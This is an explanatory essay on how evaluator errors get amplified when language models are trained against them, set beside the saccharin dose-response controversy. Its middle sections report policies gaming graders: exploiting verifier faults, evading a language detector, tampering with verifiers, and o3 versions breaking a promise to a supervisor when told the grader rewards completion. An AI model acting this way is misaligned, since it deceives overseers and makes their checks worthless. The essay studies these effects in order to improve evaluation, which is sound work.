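Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a flaw that makes an evaluator score them above every correct answer. A reviewer who draws a random sample will find the flaw in about one answer in 100. But if the developer generates 100 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, the kept answer will have the flaw whenever any of the 100 does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The flaw is then 63 times as common in use as in the reviewer's sample, even though the model and evaluator haven't changed. Training can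 make the flaw more common still, because each reward for a flawed answer makes similar answers more likely in the next round.

Training pushes a policy toward the outputs that the evaluator scores too highly. Toxicologists don't face this problem, because a chemical doesn't respond to the curve that an agency fits. Wang and colleagues add that an evaluator compresses many qualities into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can earn the same reward. Training then tends to favour whichever is easier to produce.

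### Gold and proxy reward models

Researchers had often seen this effect before anyone measured it carefully, because measuring it requires a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true quality of each answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. The proxies represented the evaluator that a developer would have in practice. The researchers then optimised policies against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were actually improving.

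They measured training pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the starting policy π₀. Summed over all possible answers y, it is

KL = Σ π(y) × ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

If a policy starts out writing long answers 10% of the time and short ones 90% of the time, and ends up writing each half the time, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. If nothing changes, it is zero. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the gold model's average score, which they set to zero for the starting policy:

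best-of-N sampling: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β ln d)

In the first formula, α measures how fast true quality rises at the start, and β measures how strongly the curve bends back down. Both depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation.

This example applies the best-of-N formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The divergence for each N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, as given earlier.

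| Answers per question (N) | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and returns to zero at d = α/β = 4. At d = 4, the developer is choosing the answer the evaluator rates highest out of 24 million, and that answer is no better than one chosen at random.

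Someone who stopped testing at N = 16 would have seen only improvement. Up to that point, the gain from each doubling of N is about 63% of the previous gain (0.39, 0.25, 0.16, then 0.10). Continuing that pattern gives a curve that levels off near 1.07. This extrapolation is sensible and gets the height of the peak nearly right, but it gives no indication that quality will fall afterwards.

The same tester would have done much better with the right formula, since two measurements are enough to find α and β. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it by running the experiment up to N = 60,000, and it predicted the result well. The extrapolation was shorter than it sounds, because 60 times as many answers is only about 30% further in d.

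For reinforcement learning the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 20 with the same α and β. That is ten times the distance for best-of-N sampling, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer, because the coefficients differ between methods and reinforcement learning covers distance much faster. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps, whereas the divergence from best-of-N sampling grows only with the logarithm of N. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare pressure across methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted true reward against the proxy's score. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point.

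### Why noise alone would not cause a decline

One might think of the proxy's score as true quality plus random noise. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, and the noise is independent of quality, then among answers with a given score

average true quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, half of any rise in the score is real. The developer gains less than the score suggests, but more selection never makes the answers worse.

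The decline that Gao and colleagues observed therefore needs another explanation. They attribute it mainly to strong optimisation finding answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better among the training examples, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. A developer who treats an evaluator's errors as noise will expect them to make training less efficient, but not harmful.

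### What later work has revised

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, so nobody should reuse their coefficients. The rise-and-fall pattern has held up better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites work that found the same pattern when developers train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper's own contribution is about how much data the evaluator is trained on, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a simple rule.

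They model the problem as picking from many answers whose true quality follows a bell curve, guided only by M pairwise comparisons. The average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min[KL, ln(1 + 2pM)])

where σ is the spread of quality and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this ceiling, and it may lower true quality.

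With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6, which best-of-N sampling reaches at about N = 5,400. Ten times as much data raises the logarithm to 9.9 but lifts the ceiling by only 14%. More labels therefore add little room for optimisation, and a KL limit copied from a project with far more data may be too loose.

Aouad and colleagues checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward each proxy could deliver grew about as the square root of ln M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 on noise-free labels. But for the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root), so the data support slow growth much more firmly than they support the square root. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and used a gold model in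 place of people, so the result still needs to be tested with a trained policy and with human judgments.

### Random errors and the quantity J

The important distinction for verifiers is between random errors and errors that a policy can learn to trigger, and Gupta and Joshi organise their survey around it. Errors are random if, whatever the answers look like, all correct ones have the same chance of being rejected and all wrong ones have the same chance of being accepted.

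For random errors, one quantity summarises the damage:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

A correct answer earns the reward with probability 1 minus the false rejection rate, and a wrong one earns it with probability equal to the false acceptance rate. J is the difference between the two. In the usual training method, the developer samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. The policy therefore learns from the difference between correct and wrong answers, and random errors shrink that difference by the factor J. (Some methods also divide by the spread of rewards in the group, which adds another factor.)

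The MATH-500 error rates given earlier imply a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and about 0.50 for the language model that did the same job. If their errors were random, a policy would learn a little over half as fast from the language model as from the checker. At J = 0, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, so the policy has nothing to learn from. When J is negative, wrong answers earn more on average, so the policy learns to give them.

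Experiments support this. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When they reversed 50%, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

However, J does not fully determine how well training works. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. In a test on programming problems with J fixed at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% with no errors. In one study, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, a larger drop than from reversing 15% in whole groups. With a fixed training budget and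 a penalty on KL divergence, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

In one result that seems to contradict the theory, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Some researchers think the training procedure amplified useful habits the model already had. Others point out that the model had probably seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given the first 60% of each. Either way, a policy's improvement on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence that the evaluator works.

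### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added faults to a verifier to see which ones did harm. They trained two small models on sums of three to six decimal numbers, so that they always knew the right answer. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to roughly 90% over 500 training steps. They then repeated the training with one fault at a time.

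| Planted fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or rejections | Slower learning, usually with a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects all correct answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite word | Stalls at a lower level |
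| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | Collapses |

False rejections did limited damage even when the verifier rejected nearly everything, because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected answers in English, one model began to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector.

False acceptances were worse. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false acceptance rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. After that, all the answers to a question usually earned the reward, so none scored higher than the others and learning stopped. J had fallen from well above zero to almost zero, although the verifier itself had not changed. A developer who measured J only once, before training, would have had the wrong value for most of the run.

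The two word-based faults led to very different results because the models behaved differently when they used each word. With the polite word, they mostly still did the arithmetic correctly, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. With the programming language, they began to write code and made up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accuracy after training with the perfect verifier was 85.6%.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with "conditional advantage", which is the true success rate of answers containing the trigger minus that of all answers to the same question, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 40% of all answers are correct but only 10% of those with the trigger are, and the standard deviation is 0.49, the conditional advantage is (0.1 − 0.4)/0.49, or about −0.6. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse, and common triggers with a positive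 one caused a stall. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out before the policy could exploit them.

The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict how accurate the policy would become. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers and so began with a higher J. Yet the policy trained against it ended up less accurate, apparently because the one-sided range taught it to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Anyone choosing between the two verifiers by the measures in the earlier sections would have picked the new one.

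These faults were planted in a simple task, and real evaluators don't always fail this way. Gupta and Joshi report a study of programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. The false acceptances inflated the policy's training reward by about 8 points but did not grow over 800 steps, and the policy's accuracy on other tests barely changed. Results with language-model judges look more like those of Egashira and colleagues. In one study, 94% of a policy's outputs became a single stock phrase that the judge accepted. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

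Slower deterioration is harder to notice. When a policy trained against a weak judge that used medical rubrics, the judge newly credited it with some criteria it hadn't met, and the share of these among all newly credited criteria grew from 39% to 65%. This trend didn't appear with a strong judge. For verifiers that compare answers with a reference, Gupta and Joshi still regard rising error during training as a hypothesis, because researchers have seldom measured it for these verifiers. Their survey also covers a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

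### Policies that aim at the grader

In all of these cases, the policy could have found the exploit by chance. It could have written an answer that happened to contain the flaw, earned a reward, and then written more like it. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail once policies could deliberately manipulate an evaluator, which their own models were too weak to do.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for reward-seeking in models (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). A model is reward-seeking, in their sense, to the extent that it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Meinke, one of the researchers, distinguishes this from reward hacking in a note (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026). A simple game-playing program can exploit a scoring fault without any concept of reward, and a reward-seeking model may behave well because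 it expects the grader to catch it cheating.

A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers set the grader's preferences against the developer's. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

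| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better. But the trend was strong on some tests and mixed on others, and the researchers don't know why.

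The effect may also be particular to some models. In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce it during a training course, using versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after training with verifiers, but it did not appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo 3 and o3 had different training runs, so this result doesn't refute the finding for o3, but it counts against the idea that training against a verifier always produces reward-seeking.

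One possible reason for the difference is how varied the training was. *Physics of RL*, which works through a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such hypotheses.

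To use invented numbers, suppose that each training step on which a habit earns extra reward multiplies its odds by 1.01. If all 1,000 steps take place in one environment, a trick that works only there is rewarded on every step, and its odds grow about 21,000-fold. If the steps are split evenly across 100 environments, the trick is rewarded on only 10 of them, and its odds grow by about 10%. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so the odds of that habit grow about 21,000-fold in both cases. Even if they start at one to 10,000, they end at about two to one.

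Satisfying the evaluator and doing the task as the developer intended both work in every environment, so variety alone doesn't favor satisfying the evaluator. The evaluator's mistakes do, because each time it rewards a wrong answer or rejects a right one, a policy that tracks the evaluator can earn more reward than one that tracks the task. If this is right, an evaluator's errors during training may also teach the policy to look for similar errors on other tasks, including errors so rare in its original answers that it would never have found them by chance.

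### Measuring error on the trained policy's own answers

An error rate measured on a fixed set of answers can still help the developer reject a bad evaluator before training begins. To justify relying on the evaluator during training, the developer has to measure its errors again on the current policy's answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, together with an independent measure of true performance. The developer needs to check more often than that during training. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, the near-miss fault took over within the first tenth of training, so a check at the end would have come about 450 steps too late.

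The evaluator's own verdicts can't replace these checks. Suppose the proof grader never rejects a correct proof and initially accepts 2.8% of wrong ones. It accepts 60% of the policy's proofs before training and 90% afterwards. If it still accepts only 2.8% of wrong proofs, about 90% of the new proofs are correct. But if the policy hasn't improved and 59% of its proofs are correct as before, the grader now accepts 76% of wrong proofs. A mathematician could easily distinguish the two cases by reading 100 accepted proofs, which would include about 0.3 wrong proofs on average in the first case and about 35 in the second.

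An audit of that size is enough to catch a collapse, but catching a slow rise requires reading more proofs. By the rule of three, 300 accepted proofs with no mistakes show that fewer than 1% of accepted proofs are wrong, but only for that stage of training, so auditing ten stages would mean reading 3,000 proofs. The auditors should draw them from the policy's ordinary training output rather than a special test, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a test of reward-seeking and choose the answer they think the testers want.

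When an audit finds errors, the developer can retrain the evaluator on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of spreading the same total distance over k rounds, with a new reward model in each. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, which they had not tested, true reward rises by β × d × ln k. In the invented case, four rounds would raise it from 5.0 to about 12 at d = 20. A new evaluator needs a new audit in any case. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers retrained a judge on the exploits they had found, which prevented the collapses seen earlier. A new search then found other exploits that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

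Mathematicians can audit the proof grader at reasonable cost on problems at levels 1 to 5. If the policy also trains on level 8 problems, a low grader error rate at the easier levels may be weak evidence of how the policy behaves at level 8. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy that can tamper with its own verifier learns to do so most readily when honest success is rare. A policy that can solve level 3 problems has little need for an exploit, but on level 8 problems an exploit may be the only way it can earn a reward.

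## When several curves fit the same data and disagree beyond it

The earlier prediction that the proof grader would accept 14.9% of wrong proofs at level 8 came from a quadratic curve. The quadratic fits the five measured rates well, but so do other curves, some of which predict very different rates at level 8. Testing more proofs at levels 1 to 5 would reduce the sampling error in each rate, but several curves might still fit. Statisticians call this problem model uncertainty, and toxicologists saw how large it can be when they studied the sweetener saccharin.

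### Saccharin and the proposed ban

By 1977, researchers had run three experiments in which they fed saccharin to rats and then to their offspring, exposing the offspring from conception onwards. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, reported in *Saccharin Risks* (1977) that all three found extra bladder cancers in the second generation, especially among males. In the Canadian experiment that prompted the ban, 12 of 45 second-generation males on saccharin developed bladder tumours, compared with none of the 42 untreated males. Saccharin made up 5% of the rats' feed, which OTA equated with 800 diet drinks a day for a person. Experiments on a single generation of rats, on hamsters and on monkeys found no effect, but OTA judged none of them comparable in design.

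The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a ban that year. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that the agency had no choice, because the Delaney Clause of US food law prohibits any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. The FDA had already banned cyclamate, the main alternative, in 1969, so the ban would have left Americans without a calorie-free sweetener. Cartons of diet drinks came with postage-paid postcards, and Congress received a large volume of mail. Congress postponed the ban and asked for more studies.

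The Delaney Clause didn't require an estimate of human risk, but Congress needed one to weigh risks against benefits. OTA reported estimates of up to several thousand bladder cancers a year and warned that they might be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. Later estimates differed by far more than that.

### The rival curves

In each of these formulas, d is the dose and P is the extra risk, as in EPA's mouse example.

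One-hit: P = 1 − e^(−qd)

Multistage: P = 1 − e^(−(q₁d + q₂d² + …))

Weibull: P = 1 − e^(−qd^k)

Probit: P = Φ(a + b log₁₀ d)

The one-hit curve assumes that a single event in a cell can start a cancer, and it is nearly a straight line at low doses. The multistage curve assumes that a cell must pass through several stages, some of which the chemical speeds up. Its q values can't be negative, and if q₁ is above zero, the curve also becomes straight at low doses. The Weibull curve replaces the q terms with one adjustable power, k. The probit curve assumes that each animal has its own threshold and that the thresholds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic dose scale. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

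Most experiments have too few dose groups to estimate the probit slope b reliably. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan proposed that analysts always set b to 1, a shallower slope than experiments usually show, and start from an upper confidence limit on the observed risk. Suppose that limit is 10%. Since Φ(−1.28) is 10% and Φ(−4.75) is one in a million, the dose must fall by a factor of 10^(4.75 − 1.28), or about 3,000, to reduce the risk to one in a million. A straight line would require a factor of 100,000, so Mantel and Bryan's rule, which they meant to be cautious, permits a dose more than 30 times higher. The FDA adopted a version of the rule for residues of animal drugs in food, then proposed in 1979 to replace it with a straight line.

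The Canadian saccharin result shows how much depends on the formula. A rat that eats 5% of its body weight a day, with saccharin making up 5% of its feed, takes in about 2,500 milligrams per kilogram. A 70-kilogram person who consumes 0.12 grams of saccharin a day takes in 1.7, roughly 1/1,460 as much. In the one-hit formula, 12 tumours among 45 rats means that qd is −ln(1 − 12/45), or 0.31. The person's extra risk is then

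0.31 / 1,460 ≈ 210 in a million

A Weibull curve with k = 2 passes through the same result, but gives

0.31 / 1,460² ≈ 0.15 in a million

The Canadian experiment used only one dose of saccharin, so its data can't favour either value of k.

### The 1978 estimates

The National Research Council's *Saccharin* (1978) compared several models and three ways of converting a rat's dose to a person's. The table gives its estimates of the extra bladder cancers per million people who consume 0.12 grams of saccharin a day throughout their lives. The multi-hit curve assumes that a cancer requires several separate hits.

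| How doses were converted | One-hit | Multistage | Multi-hit | Mantel-Bryan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight, per day | 210 | not given | 0.001 | 21 |
| Surface area | 1,200 | 5 | 0.001 | 450 |
| Body weight, per lifetime | 5,200 | not given | 0.001 | 4,200 |

For a population of 220 million, the estimates range from 0.22 cases to 1.14 million cases over 70 years. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of curve. With doses converted by surface area, the highest estimate is 1.2 million times the lowest. Using a different conversion changes the one-hit estimate by a factor of about 25 and the Mantel-Bryan estimate by a factor of 200.

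*Sweet Truth*, a 1984 article in Reason magazine, argued that straight-line estimates for saccharin were too high by many orders of magnitude. A National Academies committee on pesticides instead cited the saccharin results, in *Scientific Limitations to Extrapolating Data on Cancer Risk from Animals to Humans*, when it urged EPA to abandon its numerical estimates of human cancer risk or greatly change how it made them. The committee thought those estimates could be wrong by five or six orders of magnitude, whereas estimates of a pesticide's benefits were reliable to within one.

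### Why good fits diverge at low doses

The data usually don't rule out most of the curves. *Extrapolation From Study-Generated Data to Estimates of Human Risk* (1981), a later OTA study, explains why, using a comparison by the statistician Charles Brown. All three of Brown's curves predict tumours in half the animals at a dose of 1. The log-normal curve is the probit curve above, and the log-logistic curve has a similar S shape.

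| Dose | One-hit | Log-logistic | Log-normal | One-hit risk divided by log-normal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 84% | 84% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1/4 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 1.0 |
| 1/16 | 4% | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| 1/100 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 14 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.07% | 0.026% | 0.00035% | 200 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.007% | 0.0016% | 0.0000001% | 70,000 |

At 1/16 of the dose, a group of 50 animals would have about one tumour if the log-normal curve is right and about two if either of the others is. No experiment of practical size could tell them apart. At 1/10,000, the one-hit risk is 70,000 times the log-normal risk. (Recalculating the log-normal column from the formula gives even smaller risks at the two lowest doses than OTA printed, and a ratio of about 4.5 million.)

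The curves diverge because each predicts a different drop in risk when the dose is cut. Once the risk is small, cutting the dose tenfold reduces the one-hit risk tenfold. It reduces the Weibull risk by a factor of 10^k, which is a hundredfold if k is 2. The log-normal risk falls by a larger factor with each successive tenfold cut. Data from doses at which 10% or more of the animals develop tumours contain little information about these factors, which compound over every tenfold step down to everyday doses.

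Testing more animals helps, but not enough to settle which curve is right. The National Center for Toxicological Research, a US government laboratory, gave a known carcinogen called 2-AAF to about 24,000 female mice to measure tumour rates as low as 1%. OTA reports that a one-hit curve fitted to the liver tumours gave a dose of 0.000045 parts per million for a one-in-a-million risk. A Weibull curve gave 0.0045 parts per million, a hundred times higher. Carlborg, who made the calculation, thought the Weibull curve fitted better. Gaylor, another statistician, replied that several models fitted about equally well and that the data couldn't single out the Weibull.

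Better measurements of the dose don't show which curve is right either. For vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, researchers could estimate how much the body converts to its harmful form. *Carcinogenic Risk Assessment for Occupational Exposure to Monohalomethanes* (Nisbet, Siegel and colleagues, 1984) describes a study that fitted probit and multistage curves using this internal dose. Both curves fit the data but diverged widely at low doses. When EPA's cancer assessors switched from a one-hit to a multistage model in 1980, they admitted that no extrapolation model had a "really solid scientific basis" at such low exposures.

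### An estimate that mostly reflects the top dose

Agreement between two estimates can also mislead, because the test's design may have produced it. Cancer studies usually include a dose at or near the maximum tolerated dose. Gold, Slone and Ames define this as the highest dose that should not shorten the animals' lives, except through tumours, or leave them more than 10% lighter than untreated animals. For saccharin, this dose was 5% of the diet.

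Suppose a study gives 50 animals the maximum tolerated dose, M, and no untreated animals develop tumours. At least five treated animals must develop tumours for the result to be significant, and with exactly five, the one-hit slope q is 0.105/M. With 49, it is 3.9/M. These are the weakest significant result and nearly the strongest possible one, yet their slopes differ only 37-fold. Carcinogens differ in potency by a factor of at least ten million, according to Gold and colleagues, so most of the variation in estimated slopes between chemicals has to come from M.

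The National Academies reported that, across many chemicals, upper bounds on the low-dose slope were strongly correlated with the maximum tolerated dose, M. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.944 when analysts used the multistage model and 0.961 when they used a method that assumes no particular model. The fitted relation is close to slope = 1/M, so the dose for a one-in-a-million risk is about a millionth of M. Dividing M by a million requires no tumour counts, yet the answer is usually within a factor of about eight of the multistage result.

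Cancer studies are still needed despite the correlation, because the division works only for chemicals that have caused tumours, and it takes a study to find out which ones do. More toxic chemicals may also really be more potent carcinogens. But if two models' slopes both depend mainly on M, their agreement on a chemical is weak evidence for either slope.

Someone reviewing an evaluator can run a similar check by calculating the lowest and highest predictions the test could have produced. If nearly any result would have led to about the same prediction at level 8, the prediction depends more on the choice of levels and sample sizes than on the grader.

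### Crystals in rat urine

The toxicity of a very high dose can itself cause tumours. OTA raised this possibility in 1981 for chemicals that form bladder stones. If only large doses form stones, and only stones lead to tumours, then small doses do not cause tumours.

Researchers came to suspect something similar with saccharin. The review *Saccharin mechanistic data and risk assessment* (1996) describes a theory about male rats, whose urine is unusually alkaline and rich in sodium. In this theory, high levels of sodium saccharin combine with protein in the urine to form toxic microscopic crystals. The crystals damage the bladder lining, the cells multiply to repair it, and tumours follow. The review also reports evidence of a threshold for the damage and the cell growth.

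This theory fits particularly well with the finding that sodium saccharin makes the bladder lining grow faster than other saccharin salts or the acid form do, even though all of them release the same saccharin into the urine. The difference suggests that the growth depends on the composition of the urine and not on saccharin alone.

In 1999 the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded that the mechanism in rats was irrelevant to people, because human urine differs too much from rat urine, and moved saccharin to the group of substances it cannot classify as causing cancer in people. The FDA had withdrawn its proposed ban in 1991. In 2000 the US National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of suspected human carcinogens, and Congress repealed the warning label.

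Some scientists disagreed. Krowech, Faust and colleagues (2002), in *Evidence on the Carcinogenicity of Sodium Saccharin*, a draft for California's regulators, called the crystal theory the leading one but found that nobody had adequately shown that the crystals caused the tumours. Emmanuel Farber, who chaired the panel on saccharin's risks for the 1978 report, opposed removing saccharin from the US list, according to CSPI's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*. Studies of people don't settle the question either. Krowech and colleagues note that two of the largest found small increases in bladder cancer, but in different groups. They thought either that chance and faulty recall explained the increases or that saccharin was a weak carcinogen.

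The case against a human risk is therefore good but incomplete. It rests on evidence about urine and bladder cells, which could not have come from fitting curves to tumour counts. All ten estimates in the 1978 table relied on the assumption that what happened in the rats could happen in people. If the international agency is right, the true figure is zero, which is outside the range of those estimates.

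### Three curves for the proof grader

The proof grader's data leave a similar choice. These three curves, with x as the difficulty level and the result in percent, all fit the measured false acceptance rates acceptably:

Line: 3.44 + 1.02(x − 3)

Quadratic: 2 + 0.2625(x − 1)²

Exponential: 2 + 0.246(e^(0.7235(x − 1)) − 1)

| | Line | Quadratic | Exponential | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
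| Level 3 | 3.4% | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Level 5 | 5.5% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Where the rate reaches 4% | level 3.5 | level 3.8 | level 4.1 | level 4 |
| Level 6 | 6.5% | 8.6% | 10.9% | no data |
| Level 8 | 8.5% | 14.9% | 40.7% | no data |

The line fits worst, but if it were the true curve, chance would produce a misfit at least that large about 14% of the time. EPA normally rejects a curve only when that figure is below 10%. The three starting points lie within 0.6 of a level of one another, so the choice of curve hardly matters for the benchmark step. It matters much more at level 8, where the highest prediction is nearly five times the lowest.

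That difference could easily change a decision. Suppose 20% of the proofs written for level 8 problems are correct and the grader accepts every correct one. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong would then be 25% under the linear fit, 37% under the quadratic and 62% under the exponential.

The exponential curve passes 100% just beyond level 9, so it can't be right everywhere. This is a reason to distrust it at level 10, but not at level 8. An S-shaped curve could rise just as steeply at first and level off later.

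The developer can tell rival curves apart more easily than a toxicologist can. Dose-response curves all approach zero as doses fall, so the differences between them become too small to measure, whereas the grader's curves spread apart as tasks get harder. If mathematicians can identify 200 wrong proofs at level 7, the grader should accept about 15 of them if the linear curve is right, 23 if the quadratic is, and 41 if the exponential is. Testing a few hundred proofs just past the old limit would therefore narrow the prediction more than testing thousands more at levels 1 to 5. This method works as long as someone can tell which proofs are wrong.

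### Ranges, worst cases and averages

When no further measurement is possible, the simplest remedy is to report every curve that fits. For the proof grader, that means telling the decision-maker "8.5% to 40.7%, depending on the curve" instead of "14.9%, give or take sampling error". Whipple (1986), in *Fundamentals of Risk Assessment*, notes that analysts can usually calculate the uncertainty from sample size, but it typically matters less than how far the model departs from reality. A narrow confidence interval around one curve therefore usually leaves out the larger source of error.

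A range lets the decision-maker pick a convenient number, as both sides could with saccharin. But not every decision needs a number. OTA pointed out that a regulator who only wants to rank chemicals by potency can apply any one model to all of them. Similarly, a developer choosing between two graders may find that one does better on every plausible curve.

Another remedy is to use the worst plausible model. EPA did this in the 1980s and, according to Whipple, called the results plausible upper bounds rather than risk estimates. Industry representatives objected that the agency should first make its best estimate and then openly add a safety factor. They had a point, because the safety margins from a cautious choice of curve, dose conversion and confidence limit multiply together, and afterwards nobody can tell how large the combined margin is.

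For an evaluator, the harder problem is deciding which curves are plausible. A curve that follows the exponential up to level 5 and jumps to 100% at level 6 fits the data as well as the exponential. If the developer counts it as plausible, the worst case at level 8 is that the grader accepts everything, and more testing at levels 1 to 5 would not change that. To rule out that curve, the developer needs evidence about why the grader makes mistakes. For instance, if most of its errors come from long proofs, and level 8 proofs are only slightly longer than level 5 ones, a sudden jump is unlikely.

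Averaging is a compromise between these approaches, in which the analyst weights each model and combines the results. In its 2022 guidance on the benchmark dose, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommends a Bayesian version, which weights each model by how probable it was beforehand and how well it accounts for the data. EFSA uses the method to find a starting point near the observed data, where the models mostly agree. Averaging offers much less protection against a wrong curve at level 8, because weights based on levels 1 to 5 are little help in identifying which curve is right that far out.

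The equally weighted average of the three curves at level 8 is 21.4%. A common formula that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters gives about 6% of the weight to the line, 64% to the quadratic and 30% to the exponential. This changes the average only slightly, to about 22%. The choice of curves has a much larger effect. Without the exponential, the equally weighted average falls to 11.7%. Adding the curve that jumps to 100% to the original three raises it to 41%.

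The average rate still gives the expected harm if each wrong proof that gets through does about the same harm and the weights reflect what the developer believes. But if a rate above 30% would ruin the whole project while any lower rate would be tolerable, the developer instead needs the probability of exceeding 30%, which depends almost entirely on how much weight the steep curves get.

Averaging the 1978 estimates hides how much they disagree and what they all leave out. With doses converted by surface area, the four models average 414 cases per million, mostly because of the one-hit figure. Their geometric mean is about 7. Neither number allows for the possibility that people don't form the crystals, because none of the models did. Whipple describes the same gap in nuclear safety, where analysts can't estimate how much the accident sequences they left out would matter. Analysts can at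 least include a possibility that someone has thought of. For example, giving a 50% chance to the rat tumours being irrelevant to people would have halved the average of 414.

### Ensembles of evaluators

Developers use a similar remedy when they combine several evaluators into an ensemble. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can give similar scores to familiar answers and different scores to unfamiliar ones, just as the three curves fit the same data and diverge beyond it. Developers can then treat disagreement between the models as a warning that an answer lies outside the tested range.

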